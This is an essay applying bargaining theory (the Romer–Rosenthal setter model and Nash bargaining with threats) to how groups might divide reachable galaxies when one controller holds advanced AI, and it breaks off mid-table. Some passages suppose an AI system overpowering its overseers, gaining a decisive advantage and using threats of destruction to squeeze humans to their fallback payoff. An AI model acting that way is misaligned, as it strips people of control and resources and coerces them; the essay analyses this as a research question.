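# Disagreement points and take-it-or-leave-it offers in bargaining over the cosmic future

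## What is being divided, and what happens without a deal

Groups with different values may one day have to agree on how to use the resources of space, at a time when advanced artificial intelligence has made one group much stronger than the rest. Some writers on the long-term consequences of AI treat this as a bargaining problem. In bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties split the gains from an agreement, a party's share depends on what it would get if talks broke down and on who may make the last proposal, not on whether its claim is just. The theory can give very lopsided results when one side controls advanced AI, and much of the debate is about the conditions under which those results hold.

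### The resources

"The cosmic future" here means the use of all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The amount is vast but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe leaving today would never catch up with the most distant galaxies, however long it flew. For a probe moving at the speed of light, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the limit as

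R = ∫ dt / a(t) ≈ 16.6 billion light-years,

where the integral runs from today into the infinite future and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 10 billion, with around 100 billion stars in each.

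Settling them might take remarkably little energy. The same paper calculates that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take, at the theoretical minimum, less than a minute of the Sun's output. It also suggests that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrived first could stay for good, making the initial allocation permanent. This is a conjecture (the paper notes the apparent lack of a standard treatment of the question), but it explains why people discuss the division now, before anyone has left the Solar System.

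Distance makes the division hard to police afterwards. Even if a civilisation expanded at only about a quarter of the speed of light, half of its final volume would lie too far away ever to send a signal home. A central authority would learn of a distant theft too late, or never. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a proposal to address this by putting a superintelligent guard on every probe to stop its colony from seizing resources that belong to others.

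### The possible controllers

The controller is whoever decides what advanced AI does. It could be a company that builds the leading systems, a state that commands them, or a small group inside either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several routes to such a position. Dictators have so far needed supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters could desert. A leader with an automated army and bureaucracy would no longer face that risk. People already in office could use the same systems to stage a coup against their own institutions, and a company at the technological frontier might build a military force from scratch.

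The controller could also be an AI system with goals of its own, if it overpowered the people who were supposed to oversee it. Much of the formal work on unequal bargaining is about this case, but it also applies to human controllers. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that if AI remains a tool, the other bargaining party is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else, rather than how much the AI does.

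Nobody holds such a position yet, but companies and governments already dispute who decides what the most capable systems may be used for. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a supply chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the company argued that the government was retaliating against it for opposing the use of its AI in lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with an unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. A federal district judge had ruled against the government in a related case in August, and that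 ruling still stood.

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In bargaining terms, the two sides are litigating over what a company may be left with if it refuses a deal.

### The terms of the bargain

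The disagreement point, sometimes called the threat point, is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they fail to agree. A payoff measures how good an outcome is by that party's own standards. The surplus is the amount a deal adds to the parties' combined payoffs. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is a single final proposal. If the other side rejects it, there is no deal.

In Mohseni's account, failure to agree means whatever happens once the parties stop cooperating, which need not be war. This outcome is different from the situation each party was in before the two met, and the difference matters a good deal for the weaker side. Mohseni writes the human payoff without a deal as (1 − δ)b, where b is the payoff humans had before advanced AI and δ is the fraction of it that they lose if bargaining fails. If δ is 0.6, humans keep 40% of their former payoff without a deal, so an agreement that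 gives them 50% is an improvement. Rational humans would accept it peacefully and end up with half the payoff they had before advanced AI.

The loss can happen without violence. An AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials reduces what they can keep on their own. If it could get all it wanted without affecting what people have, δ would be zero, as Mohseni concedes, and people would lose nothing without a deal. That is unlikely if the AI always has a use for more resources.

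Whether a party always has a use for more resources depends on its values. If its values are linear, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit, while if they are satiable, a limited amount is almost as good as everything. Mohseni uses a simple satiable formula for the human payoff, u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the party's share of all resources and s is how much the party can do with those resources. If s is 20, a 5% share gives 63% of the greatest possible payoff, and a 20% share gives 98%. With linear values, the same shares give 5% and 20%.

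According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), linear values are usually altruistic and satiable ones are usually self-interested, since one person can consume only so much. The paper also gives exceptions. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies in the way that others own rare coins. A person's unmet wishes can also shift from satiable to linear. People who would settle today for a comfortable life may find, once they are rich enough to have it many times over, that their only remaining wishes grow with the resources available. A bargain may therefore be easier to strike early.

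### Why a controller would bargain at all

A controller who could take everything without losses would need some reason to negotiate. One reason is that the others may be able to fight, sabotage, or wreck what they cannot hold, and a deal spares the controller that damage. Their leverage depends on the size of the damage relative to what the controller stands to gain, so the ability to destroy a fixed amount gives them less leverage as the controller's output grows.

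A controller, whether an AI system or a human, might also depend on things the others supply, such as human labour, chips, or institutions that work only while people consent to them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that if AIs had rights such as the right to sue for damages, humans and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both, and the value of continued trade would give each side a reason not to attack the other. They acknowledge that this argument is limited, because the most capable AIs may not need anything from humans.

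Others doubt that trade would get even this far. The essay *on owning galaxies* contends that humans would be far too stupid to be anything like equal trading partners for a vastly superhuman AI, and that if many such AIs came to respect one another's property, humans would not be part of the arrangement. The second point is strong, but the first proves less than it seems to, because trade doesn't require equals. The weaker party only needs something that the stronger one wants and cannot more easily take or make. A very capable AI might well leave humans with nothing of that kind. Trade would then end because humans had nothing to offer, and the gap in intelligence would matter only as the cause of that.

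Finally, the parties may want different things. Forethought describes a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave every other accessible galaxy to the utilitarians, so each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine. An exchange like this is called moral trade when the parties make it for moral reasons. Parties can also trade on other differences. One group may care about planets in our own solar system while another is indifferent to location, or one may want its resources soon while the other can wait. Sometimes the same resources can serve two values at once, as when a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom create beings who have both.

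The prospects for a deal are poorer between two linear views that each have a particular best use for every galaxy. Having similar values does not help and may even hurt. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different deities, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because Bob wants the same resources for a rival purpose.

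Different tastes are not enough by themselves, though. Suppose that the utilitarians in the earlier case control everything, and that the majority would have nothing without a deal, can do no damage and has nothing to supply. Handing over the Milky Way would cost the utilitarians one galaxy in 10 billion. That is a tiny price, but they would get nothing for it, and a controller with linear values who cares only about its own goals would keep the galaxy. Now suppose instead that the majority would hold a few hundred million distant galaxies in the absence of a deal. It can swap them for the one it wants, and both sides come out far ahead. Differences in values create a surplus when each party would hold something that the other values more. (If the controller attached no value whatever to the Milky Way, it could give it away for free, but then it would have no reason to bargain over it either.)

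If the other parties can do no damage, supply nothing the controller needs and have nothing it wants in exchange, a deal creates no surplus. Any share they receive is a loss to the controller, so only its own values could lead it to grant one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes such a future, in which one major power has gained a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything), the time for negotiation has passed, and the losers get nothing.

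### A hundred units

Suppose a controller, C, and one other group, G, are bargaining over 100 units of reachable resources. On the estimate of 10 billion reachable galaxies, each unit is 100 million galaxies. If they reach no deal, C gets 75 units, G gets 5, and the remaining 20 are wasted.

| | C | G | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 75 | 5 | 20 |

The figures are invented. They include waste because G has some power to disrupt, and this waste represents whatever the parties would destroy in a conflict or spend on weapons and guards. Delay alone could hardly account for it. The reachable region shrinks while the parties quarrel, but by the formula for R it would take more than a billion years to lose a fifth of its volume.

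Suppose first that both parties have linear values, so that a unit of resources is also a unit of payoff and the two payoffs can be added. The disagreement point is then 75 for C and 5 for G, and the surplus is 100 − 80 = 20. G will refuse any share below 5, since it could do better without a deal, and C will refuse any share below 75 for the same reason. So G's share must lie between 5 and 25. Every division in that range wastes nothing, and the divisions differ only in how they split the 20 units that the agreement saves.

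Two powers affect the result, and the word "control" makes them easy to confuse. The power to make the final offer affects where in the range from 5 to 25 G's share falls, but doesn't change the range. The range moves when a party has the power to fix what happens without a deal. If C could arrange for a breakdown to leave it with 79 units and G with 1, the surplus would still be 20, but G's share would have to lie between 1 and 21, so the most G could get would fall by 4 units before anyone made an offer.

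Mohseni's model makes a similar distinction. It represents patience, speed and the ability to commit as a separate quantity, bargaining power, which changes the split without changing what either side would get if talks failed. Different parties can also hold the two powers. For example, a company might have the sole right to propose how its AI divides the resources, while a government decides what happens to the company and everyone else if the proposal fails.

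## The power to make the final offer: the Romer–Rosenthal setter model

The standard model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer comes from the study of local taxes. In the 1970s economists usually predicted public spending from the wishes of the median voter, who has as many neighbours wanting a bigger budget as wanting a smaller one. The prediction relies on competition. If two candidates each promise a budget, the one closer to the median voter's favourite wins, so both have reason to promise that favourite. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that many budgets are set without this competition. A school board or a highway department writes a single proposal, and residents can only vote yes or no. Since nobody else can put a budget on the ballot, the median voter can't choose a better one instead.

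Romer and Rosenthal call the party with this monopoly the setter. If the voters reject the setter's proposal, the outcome is a fallback called the reversion point, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. The reversion point serves as a disagreement point, but the law usually sets it in advance, and the setter can't change it.

### A budget and a pivotal voter

Voters in the model pay for public spending through taxes, so a larger budget E leaves each of them with less to spend privately. Voter i's payoff, Vᵢ(E), rises with the budget up to some ideal level and falls from there on. Economists call preferences of this shape single-peaked. A voter says yes if the proposal is at least as good for her as the reversion point. The setter wants the largest budget possible, knows every voter's preferences, and gets one ballot, in which everyone votes. The setter's problem is to

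maximize E, subject to b₁(E) + b₂(E) + … + bₙ(E) ≥ n/2,

where n is the number of voters and bᵢ(E) equals 1 if voter i votes yes and 0 if not.

When the reversion point is a smaller budget under the same taxes, the solution is easy to find. Each voter has a limit, the largest budget she would accept over the reversion point. The setter ranks these limits from highest to lowest, counts down until half the voters are included, and proposes exactly the limit of the last voter counted, who is pivotal.

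Suppose the pivotal voter's ideal budget is 40, and she minds a budget that is too large by some amount exactly as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Let the reversion point q lie below 40. Rejection would leave her 40 − q short of her ideal, so she will put up with anything less than or equal to 40 − q above it. The most the setter can get is

40 + (40 − q) = 80 − q.

| Reversion point q | Budget that results |
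|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 |

In the last row, the reversion point exceeds her ideal. She would approve only a cut, which the setter does not want to propose, so the budget stays at 60. When the reversion point is below 40, lowering it by one unit raises the approved budget by one unit. This one-for-one ratio depends on her preferences being symmetric, which I assume to simplify the arithmetic, but the direction of the effect does not.

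Romer and Rosenthal prove the general result in two propositions. Proposition 1 compares two reversion points, each of which lets the setter pass a budget larger than the reversion itself. If no voter finds the first reversion point worse than the second and at least one finds it better, then the budget that passes against the first is no larger than the budget that passes against the second. This is because anyone who prefers a proposal to the first reversion point also prefers it to the second, so whatever the setter can pass against the first will also pass against the second.

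Voters may disagree about which reversion budget is worse, since someone who wants little public spending may welcome a low one. Proposition 2 covers that case. If the taxes work the same way throughout and both reversion budgets lie below the median voter's ideal, the lower one leads to an approved budget at least as large. A voter who prefers a proposal of 50 to a reversion of 30 has a payoff that is still rising at 30, because it has only one peak. A reversion of 20 would therefore be worse for her than 30, so she also prefers 50 to 20. The same holds for every voter who supports the proposal, so the setter loses no votes when the reversion is lower.

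Voters can be better off when the setter is allowed to tax and spend some money without their approval. If every dollar of tax needs approval, the reversion point is 0, and in the example the budget is 80, twice what the pivotal voter wants. If the setter can spend 30 without approval, the reversion point rises to 30 and the budget falls to 50, which is much closer to the 40 she wants. Romer and Rosenthal find that a large majority of voters can benefit in this way, because a rule that requires approval for all taxes also leaves voters with no services if they refuse, and the setter can use that threat to get a larger budget.

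The setter need not want unlimited spending. If the group that sets the agenda has an ideal of 60, it will propose 60 even when it could have passed 80, and the result is otherwise the same. A controller with satiable values would be this kind of setter.

### Bridges and school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the propositions with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge means demolishing the old one, and three voters must decide by majority. Each will pay for a new bridge only up to some limit, above which she would rather keep the old one. The department needs two votes, so it proposes a bridge that costs the second highest of the three limits. A worse old bridge raises all three limits and makes the new bridge more expensive. If the old one is bad enough, the approved bridge costs so much that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one. In ordinary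 cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, as long as a new bridge is worth building at all.

The pivotal voter also changes with the condition of the old bridge. Each of the three voters is pivotal at some point, so no single moderate voter's views settle the matter. Romer and Rosenthal do see an advantage in letting a setter make a single proposal, because this always produces a decision. Over part of the range, open majority voting among the alternatives would cycle, with every option losing to some other.

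Oregon supplied a real case. School districts there could levy a certain amount each year without a vote, and anything above it needed the voters' approval. In simplified form, the amount was

BASE × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where t is the year and BASE depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1978 the multiplier had reached about 37, but 37 times nothing is nothing, and many districts had a reversion point of zero. No superintendent in the 1970s could do anything about spending in 1916, which makes the rule a good test. If the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one. If voters simply get what the median voter wants, the base should make no difference.

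Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal's *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982) examined 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. It estimated that a district needed a reversion of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Proposed budgets were about 14% higher in districts just below that threshold than in districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. In some districts, failure to pass a budget did close the schools for several months.

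Above the threshold, however, a reversion point 10% higher went with proposals nearly 2% higher, whereas Proposition 2 would suggest lower ones. This doesn't refute the model, because a version with uncertain turnout permits either direction. But the Oregon data give much stronger support to the claim that a catastrophic fallback helps the setter than to the claim that there is a smooth trade-off at every level.

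Voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. They behaved almost as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. Had they counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Many voters therefore approved budgets believing that the threat of closure was stronger than it was.

The setters were less well informed than the model assumes. A setter who knew every voter's limit would win each vote narrowly, yet only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. The first offer also wasn't final, since the law allowed further votes. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, later acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Economists still build on the model, partly by relaxing that structure. For example, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, allow for a responder who may be unable to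 judge what she is voting on.

### Dividing a fixed stock

Unlike a budget, which all voters share, a galaxy that goes to one group is lost to the others. Each party's ideal division of space is therefore to have everything, which makes the setter's calculation easier.

In the 100-unit example, C would hold 75 units without a deal, G would hold 5, and 20 would be wasted. If C makes the final offer, it offers G 5 and keeps 95, taking the whole surplus of 20. G is then indifferent between accepting and refusing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, and C could ensure this by offering slightly more than 5. C's own no-deal payoff has no effect on what G receives. If C would hold only 35 units without a deal, with 60 wasted, it would still offer G 5, and G would still have no better option.

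With several groups, the result depends on how many must agree. Suppose that without a deal, three groups would hold 2, 5 and 20 units, C would hold 53, and 20 would again go to waste. If C needs the approval of only two groups, it seeks the approval of those that would hold 2 and 5 units, because they would accept the smallest offers.

| | C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
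| No deal | 53 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Two approvals needed | 93 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every group has a veto | 73 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

C gains 40 units in the second row, 20 from the deal's savings and 20 from Group 3, which loses everything it would have had. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, give a similar example in which three legislators divide 10 units and would get 3, 3 and 4 if the proposal failed. The setter, one of the two who would get 3, takes 7, gives 3 to the other, and leaves the third legislator with nothing. This is the outcome of a single, irrevocable vote. If the setter can make further proposals, it may do worse, as in Diermeier and Fong's model, or get its favourite outcome regardless of the initial default, as in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). A division of space that the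 first settlers could defend indefinitely would be close to the irrevocable case.

Under majority approval, a good fallback can leave a group worse off. If Group 3's no-deal payoff fell from 20 to 4, C would offer it 4 units for its approval and drop Group 2, so Group 3 would gain 4 units. Promising to accept 4 while its fallback was still 20 would not achieve this, because Group 3 would do better to break the promise when its vote was decisive.

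C might even push through a deal that destroys value. If the agreement left only 70 units to divide, while the parties would hold 80 in total without one, C could offer 2 and 5, keep 63, and still get 10 more than it would with no deal.

If every group has a veto, both results change. C must now give the other groups 2 + 5 + 20 = 27 and keeps 73. It would not propose the wasteful deal, which would leave it with only 43. But each of the other groups gets only what it would have had without an agreement, and C still takes all 20 units that the agreement saves. To get more, the other groups would need some say over the proposal itself.

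Group 3 might have a remedy even without a veto, though the 1978 model leaves it out because it excludes coalitions. Group 3 stands to lose 20, so it would offer another group up to 20 to refuse the deal. To keep both of its allies, C would have to offer each of them 20 more, for a total of 22 + 25 = 47. That would leave C with 53, no better than no deal. Giving all three groups their fallbacks would take only 27. So if Group 3 can make a believable promise to share its 20 units after a breakdown, C does best to treat it as though it had a veto. Such a promise is hard to make believable, since Group 3 would be tempted to keep the 20 once the deal had failed.

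Experiments support part of this. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) had groups of three divide 100 tokens. They chose a proposer at random in each round, and each rejection carried a one-in-three chance of ending the talks and leaving the players with fixed fallback payoffs. In one version these were 0, 20 and 40. Under unanimity rule, the theory predicted average payoffs of about 13, 33 and 53, which is each player's fallback plus a third of the surplus. The surplus is split equally because each player has an equal chance of being the proposer, which the groups facing C do not have.

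As predicted, the player with the best fallback did best when agreement had to be unanimous, and was invited into coalitions less often when a majority was enough. But that player's average payoff was significantly lower only in the most unequal version, with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60. Proposers shared more evenly with their partners than the theory predicted, and offers close to the prediction often failed.

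An earlier experiment by Diermeier and Gailmard (2006), in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, came closer to the setter model because one player made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. There too, the player with the best fallback was often left out. But Miller and colleagues report that proposers with a high fallback asked for more, and that the others were more willing to accept their offers. In the setter model the proposer's fallback should not affect the offer, but people seem to treat it as a kind of entitlement.

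### Proposing and fixing the reversion point

The setter's only power here is to write the proposal, and someone else has decided what happens if it fails. Oregon later changed the fallback while still letting school boards write the proposals. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" gave every district a reversion point at least equal to its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

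Such a rule stops the setter from extracting more, but, as the earlier table shows, it also preserves what the setter has already extracted. If the setter had already pushed the budget up to 80, then 80 would become the new reversion point, and the pivotal voter, who wants 40, could no longer get the budget below 80. How much a legally fixed reversion point helps the weaker side therefore depends on which point the law picks.

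Setters have reason to want a bad disagreement point. In 1976 the US Senate was considering a bill that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal argued that it might increase waste in programmes that most legislators would never allow to lapse. An agency that controlled the proposal could present Congress with a choice between a generous budget and none. The agency would lose its whole budget if Congress refused, but it could still welcome the rule because it would not expect a refusal.

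A controller of advanced AI might not have to lobby for a bad reversion point. If its systems run the economy and the armed forces, it can largely decide what happens after a refusal. The next table shows how three possible no-deal outcomes affect the bargain between C and G. The first two come from the original example, and in the third C would wreck most of the resources.

| No-deal outcome | C makes the final offer | G makes the final offer |
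|---|---|---|
| C 75, G 5, wasted 20 | C 95, G 5 | C 75, G 25 |
| C 79, G 1, wasted 20 | C 99, G 1 | C 79, G 21 |
| C 40, G 0, wasted 60 | C 100, G 0 | C 40, G 60 |

The right to make the final offer is worth exactly the surplus, so in the first row it moves 20 units from one side to the other. If C could not set the reversion point, it could get at most 95. A party that controls both the reversion point and the final offer can get everything. It considers only what G would have without a deal and ignores its own losses, since it does not expect to suffer them. The ruinous reversion point in the last row is the best of the three for C when C makes the final offer, and the worst when G does. A party that can set the reversion point but not make the final offer has to protect its own fallback, which discourages it from threatening mutual ruin.

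In Oregon the law closed the schools, so no superintendent had to decide whether to close them, but C would have to destroy the 60 units itself. After a refusal, C could still choose the first outcome and hold 75 units instead of 40, so G has reason to doubt the threat unless C has bound itself in advance. The second outcome needs no such commitment, because C prefers 79 units to 75. A controller can therefore worsen the other side's fallback by acting in its own interest after a breakdown.

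In Mohseni's model, an AI that holds all the bargaining power, needs nothing from humans and does not care about them would leave them with exactly their no-deal payoff. If the AI's growing use of resources meant that humans would lose 90% of their former payoff without a deal, rather than 60%, the agreement would leave them 10% instead of 40%, and they would still accept it.

A veto gives little protection against a controller of this kind, because it entitles its holder only to the no-deal outcome, which the controller chooses. In the three-group example, C could keep the 27 units it would otherwise lose to the vetoes by first reducing all three fallbacks to zero.

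So far, a refusal has led to the same outcome for everyone, however each group voted. A controller may also be able to single out those who refused. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, argue that Romer and Rosenthal underestimated the setter's power by ignoring this. In their basic model, a setter makes a proposal to three legislators in each of two rounds. Each proposal spends a dollar, paid for equally by the legislators' districts, and needs two votes to pass. In the second round, the setter gives two legislators a third of a dollar each, just enough to cover their tax, and keeps the rest. The third legislator pays the same tax and gets nothing.

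The fear of being that legislator gives the setter its power in the first round. It can propose to keep the entire dollar and warn that anyone who votes no will be left out next time. A legislator who expects the others to vote yes can't stop the proposal, and voting no would only guarantee her own exclusion. All three vote yes, and each ends up worse off than if they had refused together. In the 1978 model, a proposal that passes can't leave every voter worse off, because at least half of them must find it no worse than the reversion point.

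Dahm and Glazer find that the setter loses some of this power when legislators hold entitlements, which are benefits that the setter cannot withdraw. Legislators who can trust one another to vote together are also harder to exploit. For groups facing a controller of advanced AI, the equivalent of an entitlement would be resources that the controller could not take from them if they refused its offer.

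## Disagreement points in Nash bargaining, and threats that move them

A setter takes the whole surplus because nobody else may propose anything. If both sides can make and reject proposals, G's share in the 100-unit example could fall anywhere from 5 to 25 units. Economists used to think that the outcome within such a range depended on the bargainers' skill, and they didn't try to predict it further. The mathematician John Nash thought rational parties would reach one particular division, which a theory could identify. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, recall that Nash worked out the answer as an undergraduate, in a paper for a course on international economics, before he knew that game theory existed.

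### Four conditions and a product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to two things: the payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreeing, and the pair they get if they don't agree. He assumed that both parties are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He also assumed that if two deals are possible, so is any mixture of them, since the parties can always toss a weighted coin to choose between the two. He then set four conditions for a rule that picks one deal from every such problem:

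- The rule never picks a deal if some other deal would make both parties better off.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- Changing the scale on which one party measures its payoffs, for example by multiplying them all by ten, does not change the deal.
- If some of the options disappear but the deal that the rule picked is still available, the rule still picks it.

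Only one rule satisfies all four. Write u and v for the payoffs of C and G under a deal, and c and g for their payoffs without one. The parties choose the deal that

maximizes (u − c) × (v − g),

which is the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at (0, 0) and choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of payoffs gives each party exactly 1, which is allowed because scales don't matter. No other deal can have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. So all possible deals lie on or below the line u + v = 2, and they fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge on that line. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would leave only (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing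 the extra points doesn't change the answer, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who own a few things and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The exchange is worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack, and the product of 60 is the highest that any exchange gives. The two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that Bill did better than Jack. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would not change the exchange. Nash's rule does not compare one party's gains with another's, so a group that wants to fill galaxies with bliss cannot claim a larger share by arguing that it would get more out of each galaxy than anyone else.

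In the 100-unit example, both parties have linear values, and their gains must add up to the surplus of 20.

| G's share | C's gain | G's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 25 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The product is largest when each side gains 10, so C gets 85 units and G gets 15. Nash pointed out that parties who can pay each other in something they both value linearly, such as money, always make equal profits. The shares are still far from equal, because C was 70 units ahead at the disagreement point and remains 70 units ahead in the deal.

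The fourth condition has drawn the most criticism. Suppose a treaty forbids G ever to hold more than 16 units. Under Nash's rule G still gets 15, because 15 is still allowed. But one might expect G to get less, since the most it can hope for has fallen from 25 to 16, while C can still hope for as much as 95. Nash's defence was that the parties weigh a proposed deal only against slightly different versions of it, so very different options drop out of the discussion. Later work on haggling supports him. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled parties who take turns making offers and who want to settle because they dislike delay or fear a breakdown. As the pressure to settle becomes very slight, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

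### Unequal bargaining power

The second condition amounts to an assumption that neither party is the better bargainer. Without it, the rule contains a free number α between 0 and 1, which measures C's bargaining power, and the parties

maximize (u − c)^α × (v − g)^(1 − α).

With linear payoffs, C simply receives the fraction α of the surplus.

| C's bargaining power α | C | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 |
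| 0.75 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 93 | 7 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 |

The last row is the setter's result. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) likewise point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that a party has all the bargaining power in models where only that party makes offers. They leave such models out of their survey because they hardly consider them bargaining.

Patience is one source of bargaining power. If talks can go on indefinitely and each party discounts the future at a constant rate, then in the models that Binmore and colleagues survey, the parties' powers are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A party that discounts at 1% a year has three quarters of the power against one that discounts at 3%. An AI system that expected to exist for billions of years might well be the more patient side. But if the parties hardly mind waiting and the danger is that some outside event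 will end the talks, their powers are close to equal. The disagreement point should be what the parties receive during the dispute if they are impatient, and what they would have after a breakdown if that is what they fear.

### Diminishing returns

A party's values also affect its share. Suppose that both sides get nothing without a deal, that they have equal bargaining power, and that C has linear values. If G's values were linear too, each would get 50 units. But suppose that G values x units at √x, so that it needs four times the resources to double its payoff. The product to maximize is then

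(100 − x) × √x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − x = 2x, so x is 33⅓. G gets a third of the resources and C gets two thirds.

G gets the smaller share because G is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Suppose that C demands another 10 units from an even split. Giving in would lower G's payoff from √50 to √40, about 11%, so G would rather give in than run a risk of breakdown greater than 11%. C, who would go from 50 units to 60, would accept a risk of almost 17%. Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that whichever party is less willing to risk a breakdown will concede, and Binmore and colleagues explain that this principle leads to Nash's solution. Once G is down to a third, both parties would run the same risk over a small further change, so neither has to concede. The more risk-averse party also gets the smaller share in Rasmusen's (2020) *Back to Bargaining Basics*, which uses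 a model in which each party chooses how tough to be and toughness makes a breakdown more likely.

This matters less for a group like G for two reasons. First, the effect is weaker when the fallbacks are close to the deal. With the original fallbacks of 75 and 5, a G with square-root values would get 13.9 units instead of 15, because the square root bends much less between 5 and 25 than between 0 and 100. Second, a small share may give a satiable group almost everything it wants. In Mohseni's satiable formula, with s equal to 20 and both fallbacks at zero, the Nash solution gives G only about 14 or 15 units out of 100, but those units give it roughly 94% of its greatest possible payoff.

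### Choosing a threat

In the 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent. That is reasonable for Bill and Jack, who can only trade or decline to trade, but C can do a great deal to G without G's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to parties who can threaten each other. Each party first commits itself, without seeing the other's choice, to what it will do if there is no agreement. These two commitments fix the disagreement point. The parties then reach the Nash solution for that point, and nobody has to carry out a threat.

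Let T be the total available when the parties agree. If payoffs are linear and transferable, each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

C gets c + (T − c − g)/2 = T/2 + (c − g)/2,

G gets g + (T − c − g)/2 = T/2 − (c − g)/2.

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the division. In the original example the difference is 75 − 5 = 70, so C gets 50 + 35 = 85.

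Now suppose that C can commit itself to seizing or wrecking everything G would hold after a breakdown, and that C would lose 3 units by doing so. The disagreement point moves from (75, 5) to (72, 0). Both fallbacks are worse, but the gap between them grows from 70 to 72. C therefore gets 86, one unit more than before, and G gets 14.

In general, suppose a threat would cost the other side h and the threatener k if someone had to carry it out. The difference between the disagreement payoffs moves by h − k in the threatener's favour, and its share of the deal rises by half of that:

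gain from the threat = (h − k)/2.

So a threat benefits the threatener whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. In the example, h is 5 and k is 3, and the gain is 1. The threatener loses k only if talks fail. But if C has to build weapons in advance, it pays for them even when the deal goes through, and a gain of one unit may not be worth the expense.

This is a stricter test than the one a setter faces. When C alone could make the final offer, it did best with a reversion point of 40 for itself and nothing for G, because its own losses didn't count. With equal bargaining power, that would be a terrible threat. It would cost C 35 units and G only 5, and C's share would fall from 85 to 70. The general condition is that a threat pays for C if

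α × h > (1 − α) × k.

With α at 0.9, C gains from any threat that would harm C less than nine times as much as it would harm G. The ruinous threat benefits C once α exceeds 7/8. A controller with nearly all the bargaining power can therefore gain from threats that a more evenly matched party would not make.

G can also make threats. Suppose it could spend one of its 5 units on sabotage that would destroy 10 of C's units. The table shows the result for each combination of threats, again with equal bargaining power.

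| | No deal: C, G | Deal: C, G |
|---|---|---|
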